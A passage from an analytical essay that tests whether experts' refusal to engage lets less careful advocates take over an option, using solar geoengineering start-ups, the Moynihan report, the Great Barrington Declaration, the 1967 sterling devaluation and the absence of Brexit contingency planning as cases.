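The reason may have more to do with visibility than with carefulness. ARIA is a public agency, so citizens can request its documents, and prominent scientists have attacked it for funding outdoor work at all. Stardust attracted little attention until recently because it told people very little. Talati reports that some scientists have noticed this and are considering being less open themselves. If they were, the field would do worse on two of the four marks even if no careful person left, because researchers who work in private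 don't have to spell out their safeguards or answer critics.

The growth in research has also not made it more useful. In *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, Gruener (2026) writes that twenty years after Crutzen's estimate, nobody can say whether the world could ever use stratospheric particles responsibly. Gruener, who runs the non-profit research organisation Reflective, blames the lack of a shared plan, since each team picks its own questions and each funder decides separately what to support. She proposes a plan with 45 research activities. A taboo might explain why no government drew up such a list earlier, but so might a lack of interest.

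### Blocked research, or an idea made investable?

Supporters of open research argue that shunning the research will not make demand for the technology go away, because the warming that drives the demand is getting worse. Talati argues that if universities can't run a small experiment in public, companies or armed forces will do the work out of sight, and the results could be worse for everyone. The climate scientist James Hansen has also objected to efforts to prohibit measures that the world may later need.

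Iseman's account of his motives fits this argument. He told Noema, for *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*, that he was acting in an emergency and shouldn't have to ask permission, and the article describes him as believing that academia and government had utterly failed. However, he started selling credits for actual releases, which no university had proposed to do. A successful SCoPEx flight would have given him more data on particles, but probably wouldn't have satisfied someone who wanted to start cooling the planet at once.

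The dates also fit the argument poorly. When the taboo was strongest, before 2006, nobody was selling solar geoengineering. Make Sunsets and Stardust appeared 16 and 17 years after Crutzen's essay, when research funding was reaching record levels. Both companies started before Harvard cancelled SCoPEx, so the cancellation can't have prompted them, although the project's earlier trouble in Sweden could have.

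Supporters of non-use point to research advocacy instead. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Solar geoengineering for profit* (2025), published soon after Stardust's large funding round, asked why research advocates were surprised, when years of papers and reports had presented the technology as fast and cheap and much of the research money had come from technology billionaires. Make Sunsets' website cites the work of prominent research advocates as the foundation of its scheme. One of Stardust's investors, the former Facebook executive Matt Cohler, had earlier supported two organisations that promote such research.

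The non-use camp also doubts that careful researchers can control what happens to their results. Two advocates who criticised Stardust admitted that "ultimately, we're just two researchers" and that they could not make a company act differently. The camp expects companies, armies and rival governments to decide how the technology is used, with little say for the most vulnerable countries, and thinks idealised models of a well-run programme obscure this. If it is right, better research makes the technology easier to sell but no safer.

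*Profit-seeking solar geoengineering exemplifies broader risks of market-based climate governance* (Surprise, McLaren and colleagues, 2025) draws a historical parallel with ocean iron fertilisation. Some scientists thought that adding iron to the sea would feed plankton, which would absorb carbon dioxide. After the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 introduced emissions trading, start-ups such as Planktos and Climos planned to fertilise the ocean and sell carbon credits, while research institutes in the United States, Europe, India, Japan and New Zealand were studying the method. Companies can therefore form around an option that respectable scientists are openly investigating, as long as somebody might pay for the result. Opposition led to international restrictions, but in 2012 a private venture dumped iron into the Pacific off Canada.

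The book *SuperFreakonomics* (2009) may have mattered too. In it, Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner argued that putting sulphur in the sky would be far cheaper than reorganising the world economy around clean energy, which was the argument Crutzen's critics had feared. According to Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, the book brought the idea to a wide public, and research funding, start-ups and support from some environmental groups came later. The book caused a furious row, but careful scientists had not gone silent before it appeared.

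The two explanations are compatible. Published research could have made the idea attractive to investors, while hostility to public experiments left them without a competitor. Britain now provides a modest test of the second explanation, because ARIA is funding open experiments on a scale that universities never managed. If public work crowds out private work, Stardust should find it harder to raise money. It raised its $60 million in the same year that ARIA announced its projects, which is weak evidence against crowding out, though investors may have had American or other customers in mind.

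The two camps also mean different things by keeping an option off the table. Supporters of non-use don't want to leave the field to companies, and Surprise and colleagues call for bans on commercial geoengineering as well. So far there has been only social disapproval, which puts pressure on a university with a reputation and a public ethics committee but hardly any on Iseman. An enforceable ban would apply to both. In the earlier example of a thousand speakers, an equal penalty reduced the number of people talking without raising the careless share, and a ban that covered companies might work similarly. But it would have to hold in every country from which someone could launch a balloon, because a company can move, as Make Sunsets did when it left Mexico.

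### Does research weaken emission cuts?

If solar geoengineering research weakened efforts to cut emissions, as the scientists who kept quiet feared, their silence might have been justified even if it left the field to less careful actors. So far the research has diverted very little money. The field received about $44 million a year between 2021 and 2025, while philanthropies alone spent around $15 billion on cutting emissions in 2024, and investment in clean energy passed $2 trillion in 2025. SRM360 also found no evidence that fossil fuel interests were paying for solar geoengineering work, although some funders have not disclosed everything.

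These figures don't settle the matter, because the worry is mainly about political will. A government could spend nothing on geoengineering and still put off a carbon tax because it expected a cheap fix later. Cooling credits can displace emissions cuts more directly. A customer who buys one instead of cutting a tonne of emissions adds a tonne of carbon dioxide to the air, where it will stay long after the sulphur has fallen out. Surprise and colleagues stress this point, and it means that the moral hazard is worst when a careless company sells the credits. The amount involved is still negligible, with Make Sunsets' sales at around $10,000 in November.

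### Is a company full of physicists less careful?

Stardust's staff are well qualified. The company reportedly employs 25 scientists and engineers and is looking for a particle without sulphur's known side effects. But expertise isn't one of the four marks, and the company's record on those is mixed.

The company does not state uncertainty well. According to Talati, by December 2025 it had made strong claims about its particles without publishing any peer-reviewed research. Douglas MacMartin, a researcher at Cornell University, is among those who think it is moving far too fast. The article that Spector co-wrote a year later is more cautious, at least about whether anyone should use the technology.

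Stardust has published principles on costs and safeguards but was slow to give outsiders the information they needed to check them. Cynthia Scharf, a geoengineering specialist at the Centre for Future Generations, complained in April that nobody knew what the company planned to put into the stratosphere. As for answering criticism, Stardust hired a former UN diplomat, Janos Pasztor, to advise on governance, but Talati found no outside oversight and no attempt to consult the people its work might affect. She also says the company has not always kept its promises to be open, which counts against its honesty. None of the critics mentioned here accuses it of breaking the law.

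Make Sunsets is careless in a different way. It sells credits based on a fixed exchange rate between sulphur and carbon dioxide that even supporters of geoengineering research consider scientifically suspect. Yet it publishes its revenue, spending and remaining cash every month, and in December it planned to present two posters at a large scientific conference. Its founder believes he needn't ask permission, which is the opposite of Harvard's approach, but his company is considerably more open than Stardust about what it releases, a difference that is lost when both companies are called "rogue".

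SCoPEx does better than both of them on all four criteria. Many critics would reply that its careful conduct was irrelevant, because they objected to where the research was leading.

### Who would inherit the option?

Make Sunsets and Stardust have attracted money and attention, but neither has yet cooled the planet by a measurable amount or sold its services to a government. Public demand looks weak, since Make Sunsets gained 36 new customers in November 2026. Stardust's investors are betting on future demand from governments. The third link in the backfire argument, unmet demand, is therefore mostly a forecast for solar geoengineering.

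People have long feared that someone would carry out solar geoengineering alone. Because the particles are cheap compared with the damage from warming, one country might gain enough from cooling to pay for all of it. Economists call such a country a "free driver". The World Economic Forum's *Are we at risk from rogue geoengineering?* (2013) imagined a rogue state or even an individual hijacking the technology. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reported in November on a newer Harvard study, whose researcher said rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

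That finding makes it less likely that a company like Make Sunsets will do by itself what it advertises. It is less reassuring about Stardust, which wants to be a government contractor. A government that decided to cool the planet in a hurry might buy a patented particle from the only firm that had one ready, and it would then take on the risk of anything the firm had not tested. Britain's programme makes this less likely, because it will give at least one government its own research to consult.

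Less careful actors may already be taking over the case against solar geoengineering too. Talati and Peterson wrote in *The Solar Geoengineering Debate is Breaking Down* (March 2025) that legislators in more than 25 American states had proposed bills to ban or severely restrict it, including at least 19 bills introduced that year. Many people who want such bans believe in "chemtrails", the false theory that aircraft trails are chemicals sprayed to control the weather. Talati and Peterson think a carefully drafted agreement against deployment could be good policy, but that these bills rest on misinformation and could also stop research.

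They blame this partly on the critics' silence. Some left-leaning groups that used to campaign against solar geoengineering on justice grounds said nothing about the misinformation, and Talati and Peterson suspect that a few were content to see the technology banned for any reason. Others were overwhelmed by the Trump administration's wider attack on climate policy. Fear for their reputations seems to have played little part, so Loury's model doesn't explain their silence. But anyone could use the taboo those groups had helped to create, and state legislators were drafting bans with little help from the people who knew the best arguments for them.

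## Did experts' refusal to engage shift the debates over American poverty and Covid lockdowns?

In *The Truly Disadvantaged* (1987), the sociologist William Julius Wilson criticised liberal scholars for no longer studying crime, family breakdown and drug addiction in poor black neighbourhoods. He argued that they had stopped because they had seen how critics treated Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Conservatives kept writing about these subjects, and by the 1980s their explanations dominated the debate over welfare.

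### What Moynihan argued and proposed

Moynihan was an assistant secretary of labor under President Lyndon Johnson and a strong supporter of his War on Poverty. His March 1965 report for senior officials, *The Negro Family*, argued that civil rights laws alone would not make black Americans equal. Nearly a quarter of black babies then had unmarried mothers, compared with 3 per cent of white babies, according to Coontz's *The Moynihan Family Circus*. Moynihan blamed slavery, discrimination and male unemployment for weakening poor black families. But he also thought the damage had begun to reproduce itself, in what he called a "tangle of pathology".

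His evidence for this last claim was a change in the welfare figures. From 1948 to 1962, new cases in the main cash programme for families mostly rose and fell with black male unemployment, with a correlation of 0.91. But in 1960, 1963 and 1964, unemployment fell while new cases rose. *Why Moynihan Was Not So Misunderstood at the Time*, a critical essay written for the report's fiftieth anniversary, cites a simpler explanation that Laura Carper offered in 1966. The government had loosened the programme's eligibility rules from 1962, which could explain the rise in 1963 and 1964, though not in 1960.

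The report proposed no programmes, though it is often remembered as a plea for jobs. In its final chapter, *The Case for National Action*, Moynihan (1965) wrote that he wanted to define a problem, and that any list of remedies would be incomplete and distracting. He asked only for a national effort to strengthen the black family. After that, he wrote, how black Americans ran their affairs was "none of the nation's business". Readers could therefore supply their own remedy, and some feared this remedy would be a lecture on morals.

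Johnson liked what he heard of the report and had Moynihan help write his June 1965 speech at Howard University on black poverty. Then someone leaked the report to the press. The government formally released it soon after the August riot in Watts, a black district of Los Angeles, when many readers were looking for an explanation of the violence.

### What the critics did to him

Some critics answered Moynihan's argument. Carper and the sociologist Herbert Gans disputed his reading of the welfare figures, and the anthropologist Carol Stack later argued that households headed by women were a sensible adaptation to poverty. Steinberg (2011), in *Poor Reason*, maintains that nobody objected to the facts, which were already well known. In his view, Moynihan mistakenly treated weak families as a main cause of continuing poverty when they were a result of it.

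Other critics attacked Moynihan himself. The Wilson Quarterly's *He Told Us So* (2009) summarises the introduction to a 2009 reassessment of the report, edited by the sociologists Douglas Massey and Robert Sampson. By their account, critics pilloried Moynihan as a racist and a sexist, his former liberal friends called him a bigot, and Johnson disowned the report. Moynihan still went on to advise other presidents and sit in the Senate.

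Wilson had a similar experience. In *The Declining Significance of Race* (1978) he argued that class now affected black Americans' prospects more than race did. Liberals denounced him, and black sociologists protested through their own professional association when the American Sociological Association gave the book a major award. According to American RadioWorks, people labelled him a neo-conservative although he was an avowed liberal. President Reagan's staff made the same mistake, which is of the kind Loury's model predicts. They invited Wilson to the White House because the president wanted to talk with black conservatives, and he had to telephone to correct them.

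The first link, a penalty for speaking, is therefore well documented. But Wilson also won the award, and leading universities competed to hire him. A doctoral student choosing a thesis topic had less protection than he did.

### Did the research stop?

Wilson said in a 1988 Harvard lecture that the controversy had discouraged liberal scholars from serious research on the problems of the ghetto for more than a decade. Social Science Space's *The War We Are Regrettably Not Fighting* (2013) quotes Massey recalling the same period as "a time in the wilderness". Harvard's president, Derek Bok, introduced Wilson's lecture by saying that scholars had done surprisingly little work on poverty since the end of the 1960s.

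Coontz and Steinberg both call the story of stifled research a myth. Coontz concedes that there was little discussion of family structure and poverty between 1965 and 1973, but attributes this to falling poverty. When wages and employment worsened after 1973, politicians enthusiastically took up Moynihan's analysis. Steinberg says that the row over Moynihan's report produced a body of critical scholarship, including Stack's study of how poor single mothers relied on relatives and neighbours. He also points to the large volume of 1980s writing about an "underclass", which he regards as a restatement of Moynihan's argument.

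Their examples don't quite address Wilson's claim. Coontz quotes writers from 1990 and 1993, and most of Steinberg's underclass articles appeared between 1986 and 1988, so neither shows what liberal scholars were doing in the 1970s. A wave of alarming journalism after a decade of scholarly silence is close to what Wilson complained about. Stack's work does date from the 1970s, but it emphasised the strengths of poor families, and Wilson complained that scholars had left out the harm.

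Government-funded research is better evidence against a general silence. From 1968 the government ran large experiments that guaranteed poor families a minimum income, and by the late 1970s some researchers were reporting that the payments seemed to make couples more likely to separate. In 1975 the economists Heather Ross and Isabel Sawhill published a book on the growth of families headed by women. So scholars kept studying poverty and family structure, but frank field research by liberals on destructive behaviour in poor black neighbourhoods seems to have become rare.

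Fear may not be the only reason scholars avoided the subject. In "Hidden Agenda", an extract from his book in the University of Chicago Magazine, Wilson says that many avoided it to protect their work from charges of racism. But he also describes young black intellectuals in the late 1960s who wanted to emphasise the positive side of black life and who saw behaviour that others called pathological as a way of surviving. Any who sincerely held that view and published it were not censoring themselves.

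The second link, unequal withdrawal, is therefore mostly conjecture in this case. Wilson and Massey were well placed to know what their colleagues feared, but neither their recollections nor their critics' replies include a count of studies before and after 1965. A researcher could make one, and could ask surviving sociologists whether they dropped a project and why. The researcher would also need to check whether the people who left had been more careful than those who stayed. That is plausible, since Wilson praises the field studies of the 1960s as careful.

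### Was Charles Murray less careful?

In Wilson's view, the political scientist Charles Murray was the conservative who did most to fill the gap. In *Losing Ground* (1984), Murray argued that poverty had stopped falling, despite far higher government spending on it, because welfare had made it rational for poor people to make choices that helped them immediately but harmed them later. He illustrated this with an imaginary couple, Harold and Phyllis, who are poor, unmarried and expecting a child. Under the rules of 1960, they do best if they marry and Harold takes a bad job, but under those of 1970, they do better if they live together unmarried on her benefits and he works only occasionally. Murray concluded by imagining the abolition of all federal welfare and income support for working-age people, who would have to rely on jobs, relatives, friends and local services.

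His evidence had a serious weakness. The economists David Ellwood and Lawrence Summers showed that the real value of cash benefits fell after the early 1970s, while the share of children living with single mothers kept rising. If generous benefits had been the main reason couples didn't marry, that rise should have slowed. Other critics complained that Harold and Phyllis lived in Pennsylvania, where benefits had risen unusually fast.

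Yet Murray does reasonably well on the four marks of care. He called his proposal a thought experiment, said plainly what it would abolish, and answered his critics in print. He does worst on uncertainty, because he drew a sweeping conclusion from trends that had several possible causes. Wilson complained that conservative writers lacked first-hand knowledge of the ghetto. That is a fair criticism of their research, but Moynihan's report also relied heavily on official statistics. On this evidence, Murray had a different view and a shaky argument for it, but he was considerably less reckless than the backfire argument predicts.

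### Why conservatives won the argument over welfare

It is hard to credit Murray's *Losing Ground*, or the liberal silence before it, with much of the change in policy. Reagan had campaigned against welfare in 1976, won the presidency in 1980, and signed cuts to it in 1981, three years before the book appeared. The book gave his supporters a justification for cuts they already wanted.

Massey and Sampson believe that the near-taboo left the question to conservative scholars, who blamed poverty on personal failings instead of slavery and joblessness. But they also describe other causes that did not depend on scholars' silence. The Vietnam War consumed the money that might have paid for jobs, so officials settled on affirmative action, which was cheaper. When the economy faltered in the 1970s, affirmative action set black and white workers against each other, and many white voters turned to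 the right.

Wilson thinks that liberals' demoralisation also "cleared the path" for conservatives. The most ambitious anti-poverty programme in the country's history had failed to reduce inner-city poverty as liberals had expected, and they couldn't explain why. Some may have fallen silent because they had run out of explanations, without anybody threatening them.

It is also unclear whether a calmer reception for Moynihan's report would have led to a jobs programme. *Why Moynihan Was Not So Misunderstood at the Time* shows that Johnson's economic advisers had already rejected large public works in favour of tax cuts. The civil rights leaders Bayard Rustin and A. Philip Randolph still campaigned for jobs, and in 1966 they supported a "Freedom Budget" of $180 billion over ten years. Their campaign failed even though they were respectable and argued openly, which makes it less likely that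 the treatment of Moynihan's report kept the government from creating jobs.

The third link, unmet demand, is partly documented. Many voters were unhappy with welfare, and conservative writers offered them an explanation. But no one has shown that those voters would have listened to liberal sociologists if there had been more of them.

Who inherited the debate is easier to examine because Congress eventually passed a law. In 1996 it replaced the old cash programme with one that limited most families to five years of federal support. President Clinton, who signed the law, had said three years earlier that Murray's analysis was essentially right, though he doubted the remedy. Clinton also said that *The Truly Disadvantaged* had made him see race and poverty "in a different light". The law moved in Murray's direction but kept food stamps and public health insurance for the poor, both of which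 his thought experiment would have abolished.

By then liberal scholars had been studying the subject again for about a decade. The welfare experts Ellwood and Mary Jo Bane, his Harvard colleague, had joined Clinton's government to design a reform that combined time limits with training and jobs. Congress passed a harsher law. Moynihan, by then a senator, voted against it, and Bane resigned in protest. The return of careful scholars had not prevented the outcome they feared. The simpler explanation is that Republicans had won control of Congress in 1994, though defenders of Wilson could say that the scholars returned too late, after conservatives had shaped public opinion.

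### Focused protection

The question of silenced experts came up again in the Covid pandemic. On 4 October 2020, Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard signed *The Great Barrington Declaration*, named after the Massachusetts town where a libertarian think tank had hosted them. They argued that lockdowns were doing devastating harm, including fewer childhood vaccinations and missed cancer screenings, and proposed a policy they called "focused protection".

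The risk of dying from Covid was more than a thousand times higher for the old and infirm than for the young. The Great Barrington Declaration called for people at low risk to return to normal life at once, with schools, restaurants and offices open. Many would catch the virus and recover with some immunity. Once enough people were immune, a state known as herd immunity, the virus would spread less easily and the danger would fall for everyone, including the old. In the meantime, nursing homes would test staff and visitors often and use staff who had already recovered from Covid, while older people living at home would have groceries delivered and meet relatives outdoors.

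Supporters considered the plan both humane and practical. Hulme, in *COVID-19*, called it more compassionate and just than lockdowns, and believed any vaccine would arrive too late to prevent enormous harm to society. *Covid-19* (2020), a news report in the medical journal BMJ, reported almost 6,300 medical practitioners and public health scientists among the signatories within three days. But anyone could sign online, and pranksters soon added invented doctors.

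### "A quick and devastating" reply

On 8 October, Francis Collins, the director of the US National Institutes of Health, emailed his colleague Anthony Fauci about "three fringe epidemiologists" whose proposal was getting a lot of attention. He wanted "a quick and devastating published take down of its premises". The email became public in December 2021 after a freedom of information request, and critics of lockdowns have since treated it as proof of an attempt to suppress debate.

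In the email, Collins asked for a published attack on the proposal's premises, which is an ordinary form of rebuttal. He also described its authors as "fringe," a remark about their standing that he repeated to The Washington Post a few days later. His agency is the world's largest public funder of medical research, so scientists who depended on its grants had reason to notice. It is not known whether any of them kept quiet as a result.

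Thirty-one researchers published a rebuttal in mid-October, in a letter to the medical journal The Lancet later known as the John Snow Memorandum. They called herd immunity through infection "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". They argued that uncontrolled spread among the young would reach the old as well, because the two groups live and work together, and that the vulnerable, as much as 30 per cent of the population in some places, were too many to isolate. They also warned that some younger people would suffer long illnesses, and that the epidemic might keep returning because nobody knew how long immunity would last. They conceded that lockdowns had harmed health and the economy, but recommended restrictions until governments could test people and trace their contacts effectively.

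Health officials and thousands of doctors also condemned the declaration as dangerous and nearly impossible to carry out, according to a PolitiFact fact-check. ContagionLive's *Herd Immunity Again Addressed in Great Barrington Declaration* (2020) covered the same dispute for medical readers.

### Did the debate close too early?

Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, two political scientists at Princeton, think experts' refusal to engage did shift the debate over Covid lockdowns. In *In Covid's Wake* (2025), they point out that official plans written before the pandemic had called the evidence for closing schools and businesses weak and warned of the harm closures could do. Governments closed them anyway in the spring of 2020, and many experts began to treat doubt as a moral failing. They also compare American states and find that, before vaccines arrived, those with longer and stricter closures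 did not have clearly lower death rates from Covid. They see the reception of the Great Barrington Declaration as part of the same intolerance of doubt.

Their critics reply that people debated the declaration widely. Its three authors also had more access to government than most professors get. Gupta put her case against a new lockdown to the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, in September 2020, and all three met the US health secretary the day after they signed the declaration. The British health secretary, Matt Hancock, explained in the House of Commons why he rejected it.

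Critics also reply that the proposal was wrong. The first successful Covid vaccine trial reported results on 9 November 2020, and Britain began vaccinating people a month later. Letting the virus spread among the young that autumn would have infected many of them, and some of their grandparents, just before they could have been vaccinated. The comparison between states is also hard to interpret, because governors tended to tighten restrictions when infections rose, and frightened people stayed at home whatever the rules were.

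Both sides could be right, because they are mostly describing different months. Governments made their most drastic decisions in March and April 2020, when there was little time to argue and doubters faced a lot of hostility. By October the argument was public and detailed. Macedo and Lee's complaint applies more strongly to the spring, and to school closures that lasted into 2021 in parts of America, than to the declaration.

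### Who fell silent, and who kept talking

Some penalties for opposing lockdowns are well documented. In 2021, YouTube removed a video of a discussion between Florida's governor and the three scientists who wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, because panellists had contradicted official advice on masks for children. Jay Bhattacharya, one of the three, joined a lawsuit that accused the federal government of pressing social media companies to suppress such views. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the government had acted unlawfully. Scientists who publicly defended restrictions reported death threats, so people on both sides faced penalties for their views.

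The best sign that careful people drew back comes from the debate over schools. In June 2020 the American Academy of Pediatrics urged officials to start from the goal of having children "physically present in school", and set out precautions. In early July, President Trump demanded that schools reopen, and his education secretary cited the academy's advice. Days later the academy issued a joint statement with the main teachers' unions that put more weight on local infection rates and funding. The academy may have wanted to avoid being taken for an ally of the president, as Loury's model would suggest. But infections were also rising sharply that month, which was a good medical reason for caution, and the academy continued to publicly support reopening when it was safe. At most, it shaded its advice, as in Morris's model. The idea that careful people withdrew more than others remains conjecture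 for Covid as well.

The third link only partly fits the Covid case. There was demand for an end to restrictions, and Florida had lifted most of its own before the declaration appeared. But professors at three of the world's best-known universities met this demand, rather than newcomers with nothing to lose.

They weren't always careful. The declaration didn't estimate how many people would die under its plan. Many vulnerable people lived with younger relatives who would be catching the virus, and the declaration said only that public health professionals could work out measures for such households. In May 2020, Gupta said the epidemic was on its way out in Britain, which was badly wrong. Collins's hostility can't have caused that remark, because he didn't call her a fringe epidemiologist until months later. The memorandum was also overconfident in places, since infection turned out to give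 many people lasting protection against severe illness, though not against reinfection.

### From fringe to the head of the agency

Bhattacharya's later career looks like a clear case of inheritance. In November 2024 Trump nominated him to lead the National Institutes of Health, the agency that Collins had run, and mentioned the declaration in the announcement. The Senate confirmed him 53 to 47 in March 2025. Gupta stayed at Oxford, but in June the new health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, replaced every member of the government's vaccine advisory committee and made Kulldorff its chairman.

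The connection between the appointments and Collins's email is conjecture. Trump won the 2024 election for many reasons, and he would probably have chosen an opponent of lockdowns to run the agency even if Collins had been polite. But the hostility did give Bhattacharya a reputation as a scientist whom the establishment had tried to crush, which helped him with Trump. His appointment didn't let him carry out his proposal for focused protection, because there were no lockdowns left to replace in 2025. It gave him control of a research budget of nearly $50 billion instead.

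Collins has changed his mind about part of the dispute. At a public discussion in 2023, he said health officials had mistakenly attached infinite value to saving a life and none to whether their advice disrupted people's lives, ruined the economy or kept children out of school. The declaration had made a similar point about the harms of lockdown, though Collins didn't endorse its remedy.

Bhattacharya promised to encourage dissent at the agency. In June 2025 more than 300 of his staff, most of them anonymously, signed a protest against the cancellation of research grants for political reasons. They called it the Bethesda Declaration, modeling the name on his own declaration. He replied that respectful dissent in science was productive, although he thought they had misunderstood his policies.

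## What happens when a government forbids its own officials to discuss an option?

A government can order its own officials not to discuss an option or plan for it more easily than it can restrict professors. British ministers did this with devaluing the pound in the 1960s and leaving the European Union in 2016. In both cases, the main risk was that the government would be unprepared, rather than that worse advocates would take over the argument. Senator Cooper had feared the same lack of preparation over surrender terms in 1958.

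### Ruling out devaluation

Under a fixed exchange rate, a government promises to keep its currency at a set price in another currency. When too many people want to sell the currency, the central bank buys it with its reserves of gold and foreign money. If the reserves run low, the government can borrow more, reduce spending at home to cut imports, or devalue, which means lowering the promised price.

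The pound was worth $2.80 when Harold Wilson's Labour government took office in October 1964. Officials forecast that Britain's deficit with the rest of the world would reach £800 million that year, more than twice later estimates. Wilson, his chancellor James Callaghan, and George Brown, who ran the new Department of Economic Affairs, decided not to devalue. Wilson then barred the subject from Cabinet, according to the historian Newton (2007) in *The two sterling crises of 1964 and the decision not to devalue*. It stayed off the agenda until July 1966, when senior ministers insisted on raising it. Bennett, in *What's The Context?*, calls devaluation an "unmentionable word" in official discussions and says that papers mentioning it were burned.

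The three ministers had economic reasons for their decision. Treasury officials thought devaluing would be an act of desperation that might lead other countries to devalue in return. It might also frighten foreigners into withdrawing the money they held in pounds, which came to about five times Britain's reserves. British goods were not clearly overpriced either, since wage costs per unit of output had risen by 11 per cent since 1958, compared with 22 per cent in West Germany.

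But Labour had already devalued in 1949, and Wilson didn't want the party to become known for devaluation. The History of Government blog (2017) notes that people often used the word "moral" about the decision, and that the minister Barbara Castle remarked in her diary on Callaghan's "high moral tone" when he described devaluation as a defeat. So the ban had a practical purpose but was also something of a taboo.

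### The forever unmentionable

Officials planned for devaluation anyway. Newton (2010) explains in *The Sterling Devaluation of 1967, the International Economy and Post-War Social Democracy* that from early 1965 a group from the Treasury and the Bank of England met under the initials F.U., for "forever unmentionable".

The World Gold Council's *Discussion of Devaluation Strategy at the UK Treasury, 1965* reproduces part of a top-secret note of the group's seventh meeting. Ten officials discussed whether London's gold market could stay open after a devaluation. They noticed that their draft didn't cover what to do if the Americans refused to help, and one of them agreed to add it. They also discussed whether to choose a new fixed rate or let the market set the pound's value for a while. Robert Neild, an adviser who had wanted to devalue in 1964, had written his own paper on this, and the group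 included it in the dossier for ministers as his personal position. The officials were careful in most of the ways that matter here, but no outsider could criticise their work because it was secret.

The plans eventually included measures to reduce demand at home and a "War Book", a timetable of every step from briefing departments to telling foreign governments. Officials expected a new rate of $2.40 to $2.45. They thought a cut of about 15 per cent was small enough that other rich countries wouldn't retaliate.

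Wilson and Callaghan turned to these plans in early November 1967. A war in the Middle East had closed the Suez Canal, dock strikes had held up exports, and holders of pounds were moving their money elsewhere. The two men chose Saturday 18 November because the markets would be closed, and that evening the government announced a new rate of $2.40 to the pound.

Most historians say the government was forced to devalue because it had run out of alternatives. Newton argues instead that Wilson and Callaghan had decided to devalue by 13 November, and that three days later Britain could have raised nearly $3.3 billion to defend the old rate. They turned the loans down because they were short-term or came with conditions that the two men expected to increase unemployment. On either account, the Treasury had a plan despite the ban.

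### Who argued for it in public?

The ban covered the government, but others went on discussing devaluation in respectable places. Fred Hirsch, a financial journalist and economist, made the case for it in his 1965 book *The Pound Sterling*. He argued that a lower pound would raise exporters' profits and so encourage them to sell more abroad, provided the government restrained spending at home. He called the book a polemic, but he acknowledged his proposal's main drawback, that British consumers would have to make do with less.

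The economist Roy Harrod replied to such arguments in The Times in 1966, warning that more expensive imports would raise wages and prices until the advantage disappeared. Joan Robinson, John Hicks and Lionel Robbins, who disagreed about much else, were also sceptical. *Devaluation Scare*, a New Zealand newspaper article from December 1964, reported that the pound had just come closer to devaluation than at any time since 1949. The journalist Henry Brandon published a book in 1966 about the struggle to save the pound, and Lobster's *Historical Notes* finds that government papers released much later support most of its key points.

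The government kept some careful advocates out of the debate over devaluation. Neild, his fellow adviser Nicholas Kaldor and the minister Anthony Crosland had all favoured devaluing in 1964, but none of them could campaign for it while in office. Wilson later claimed that hardly any serious commentators were calling for devaluation at the start of November 1967. He had an obvious interest in saying so. If he was right, commentators may have found the case weak or kept quiet for fear of harming the pound.

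Careless advocates didn't replace the silenced officials. The most damaging talk seems to have come from the French government, which leaked stories about the pound's weakness to the press during negotiations over British entry to the European Economic Community. Newton attributes the leaks to President Charles de Gaulle's wish to undermine the dollar, which a fall in the pound would expose to speculators. De Gaulle would have had that motive even if British officials had talked freely.

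### When talk moves the market

Wilson's ban had a better justification than most taboos because people who expect a devaluation can help cause one. Suppose a trader sells £1,000 at $2.80 and receives $2,800. If the pound falls to $2.40, she can buy back £1,167. If it doesn't fall, she gets her £1,000 back and loses only dealing costs and perhaps some interest. A credible rumour is therefore enough to make her sell, and when many traders sell at once, the central bank uses up the reserves it needs to maintain the exchange rate.

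This happened in 1967. Britain applied to join the European Economic Community in May, and many people thought membership would require a lower pound. Newspapers and members of Parliament discussed the possibility, which added to the selling of pounds. By November the government had borrowed nearly $5 billion, according to The Independent.

The clearest example came on Thursday 16 November, a few hours after the Cabinet had agreed to devalue. Robert Sheldon, a Labour backbencher, had seen reports of a rescue loan and asked in Parliament what conditions would come with it. Callaghan couldn't truthfully confirm the loan, and if he denied it, traders would guess that devaluation was coming. He declined to comment, but traders still guessed it. The Bank of England spent almost $1.6 billion supporting the pound before the weekend. Buying those dollars back at the new rate would have cost about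 £90 million more than the Bank had received for them, though some of the selling of pounds would have happened without Sheldon's question.

The ban on discussion also had drawbacks. Most of the Cabinet couldn't question the policy for nearly two years, while the government cut back its plans for investment and growth to reassure its creditors. Historians who think Britain should have devalued in 1964 regard this as a great waste. Newton thinks the original refusal to devalue was justified, but a good decision can become a bad one as circumstances change, and ministers who can't discuss it are less likely to notice. The economists Alec Cairncross and Barry Eichengreen thought the case for devaluing was perhaps unconvincing in 1964 but clear by the spring of 1967.

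The government also had to mislead people. It repeatedly promised that the rate would not change, and the Bank used foreign loans to make its published reserves look healthier than they were. In November 1967, Wilson worried that after so many denials nobody would believe a promise to defend the new rate.

### No plan for a Leave vote

On 23 June 2016 British voters decided by 52 to 48 per cent to leave the European Union. David Cameron's government had campaigned to remain. The Treasury and the Bank of England had prepared for turmoil in the financial markets, but ministers had decided that other departments should make no contingency plans for leaving.

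Philip Hammond, the foreign secretary, defended the decision two weeks later in evidence to MPs, transcribed in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Policy Developments July 2016* (2016). He told the MPs that it had not been an oversight. He said people had accused him and others of scaremongering when they warned about the consequences of leaving. If officials had collected evidence of those consequences and it had become public, he argued, voters would have seen it as "an unwarranted intervention in the course of the campaign".

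In its report of 20 July, which Foster (2016) quotes at length in *Brexit*, the committee said that the decision "amounted to gross negligence". It thought the lack of planning had increased uncertainty in Britain and among its allies and made the new government's task substantially harder. Civil Service World's *Lack of post-Brexit defence planning put politics over security, says committee* reported that a second parliamentary committee, on national security, had accused the government of putting political interests first.

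Even so, leaving the European Union remained open to debate. Cabinet ministers campaigned for it, and so did the committee's chairman, Crispin Blunt. The government had published papers on how a country leaves and on the alternatives to membership. In April, Blunt's committee examined the implications of leaving, and a House of Lords committee published an analysis of the withdrawal process seven weeks before the vote, according to the European Union Committee's *Report on 2016-17*. Careful public work therefore continued, but departments didn't use it to assign staff, gather data or develop detailed options.

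### Could they have planned?

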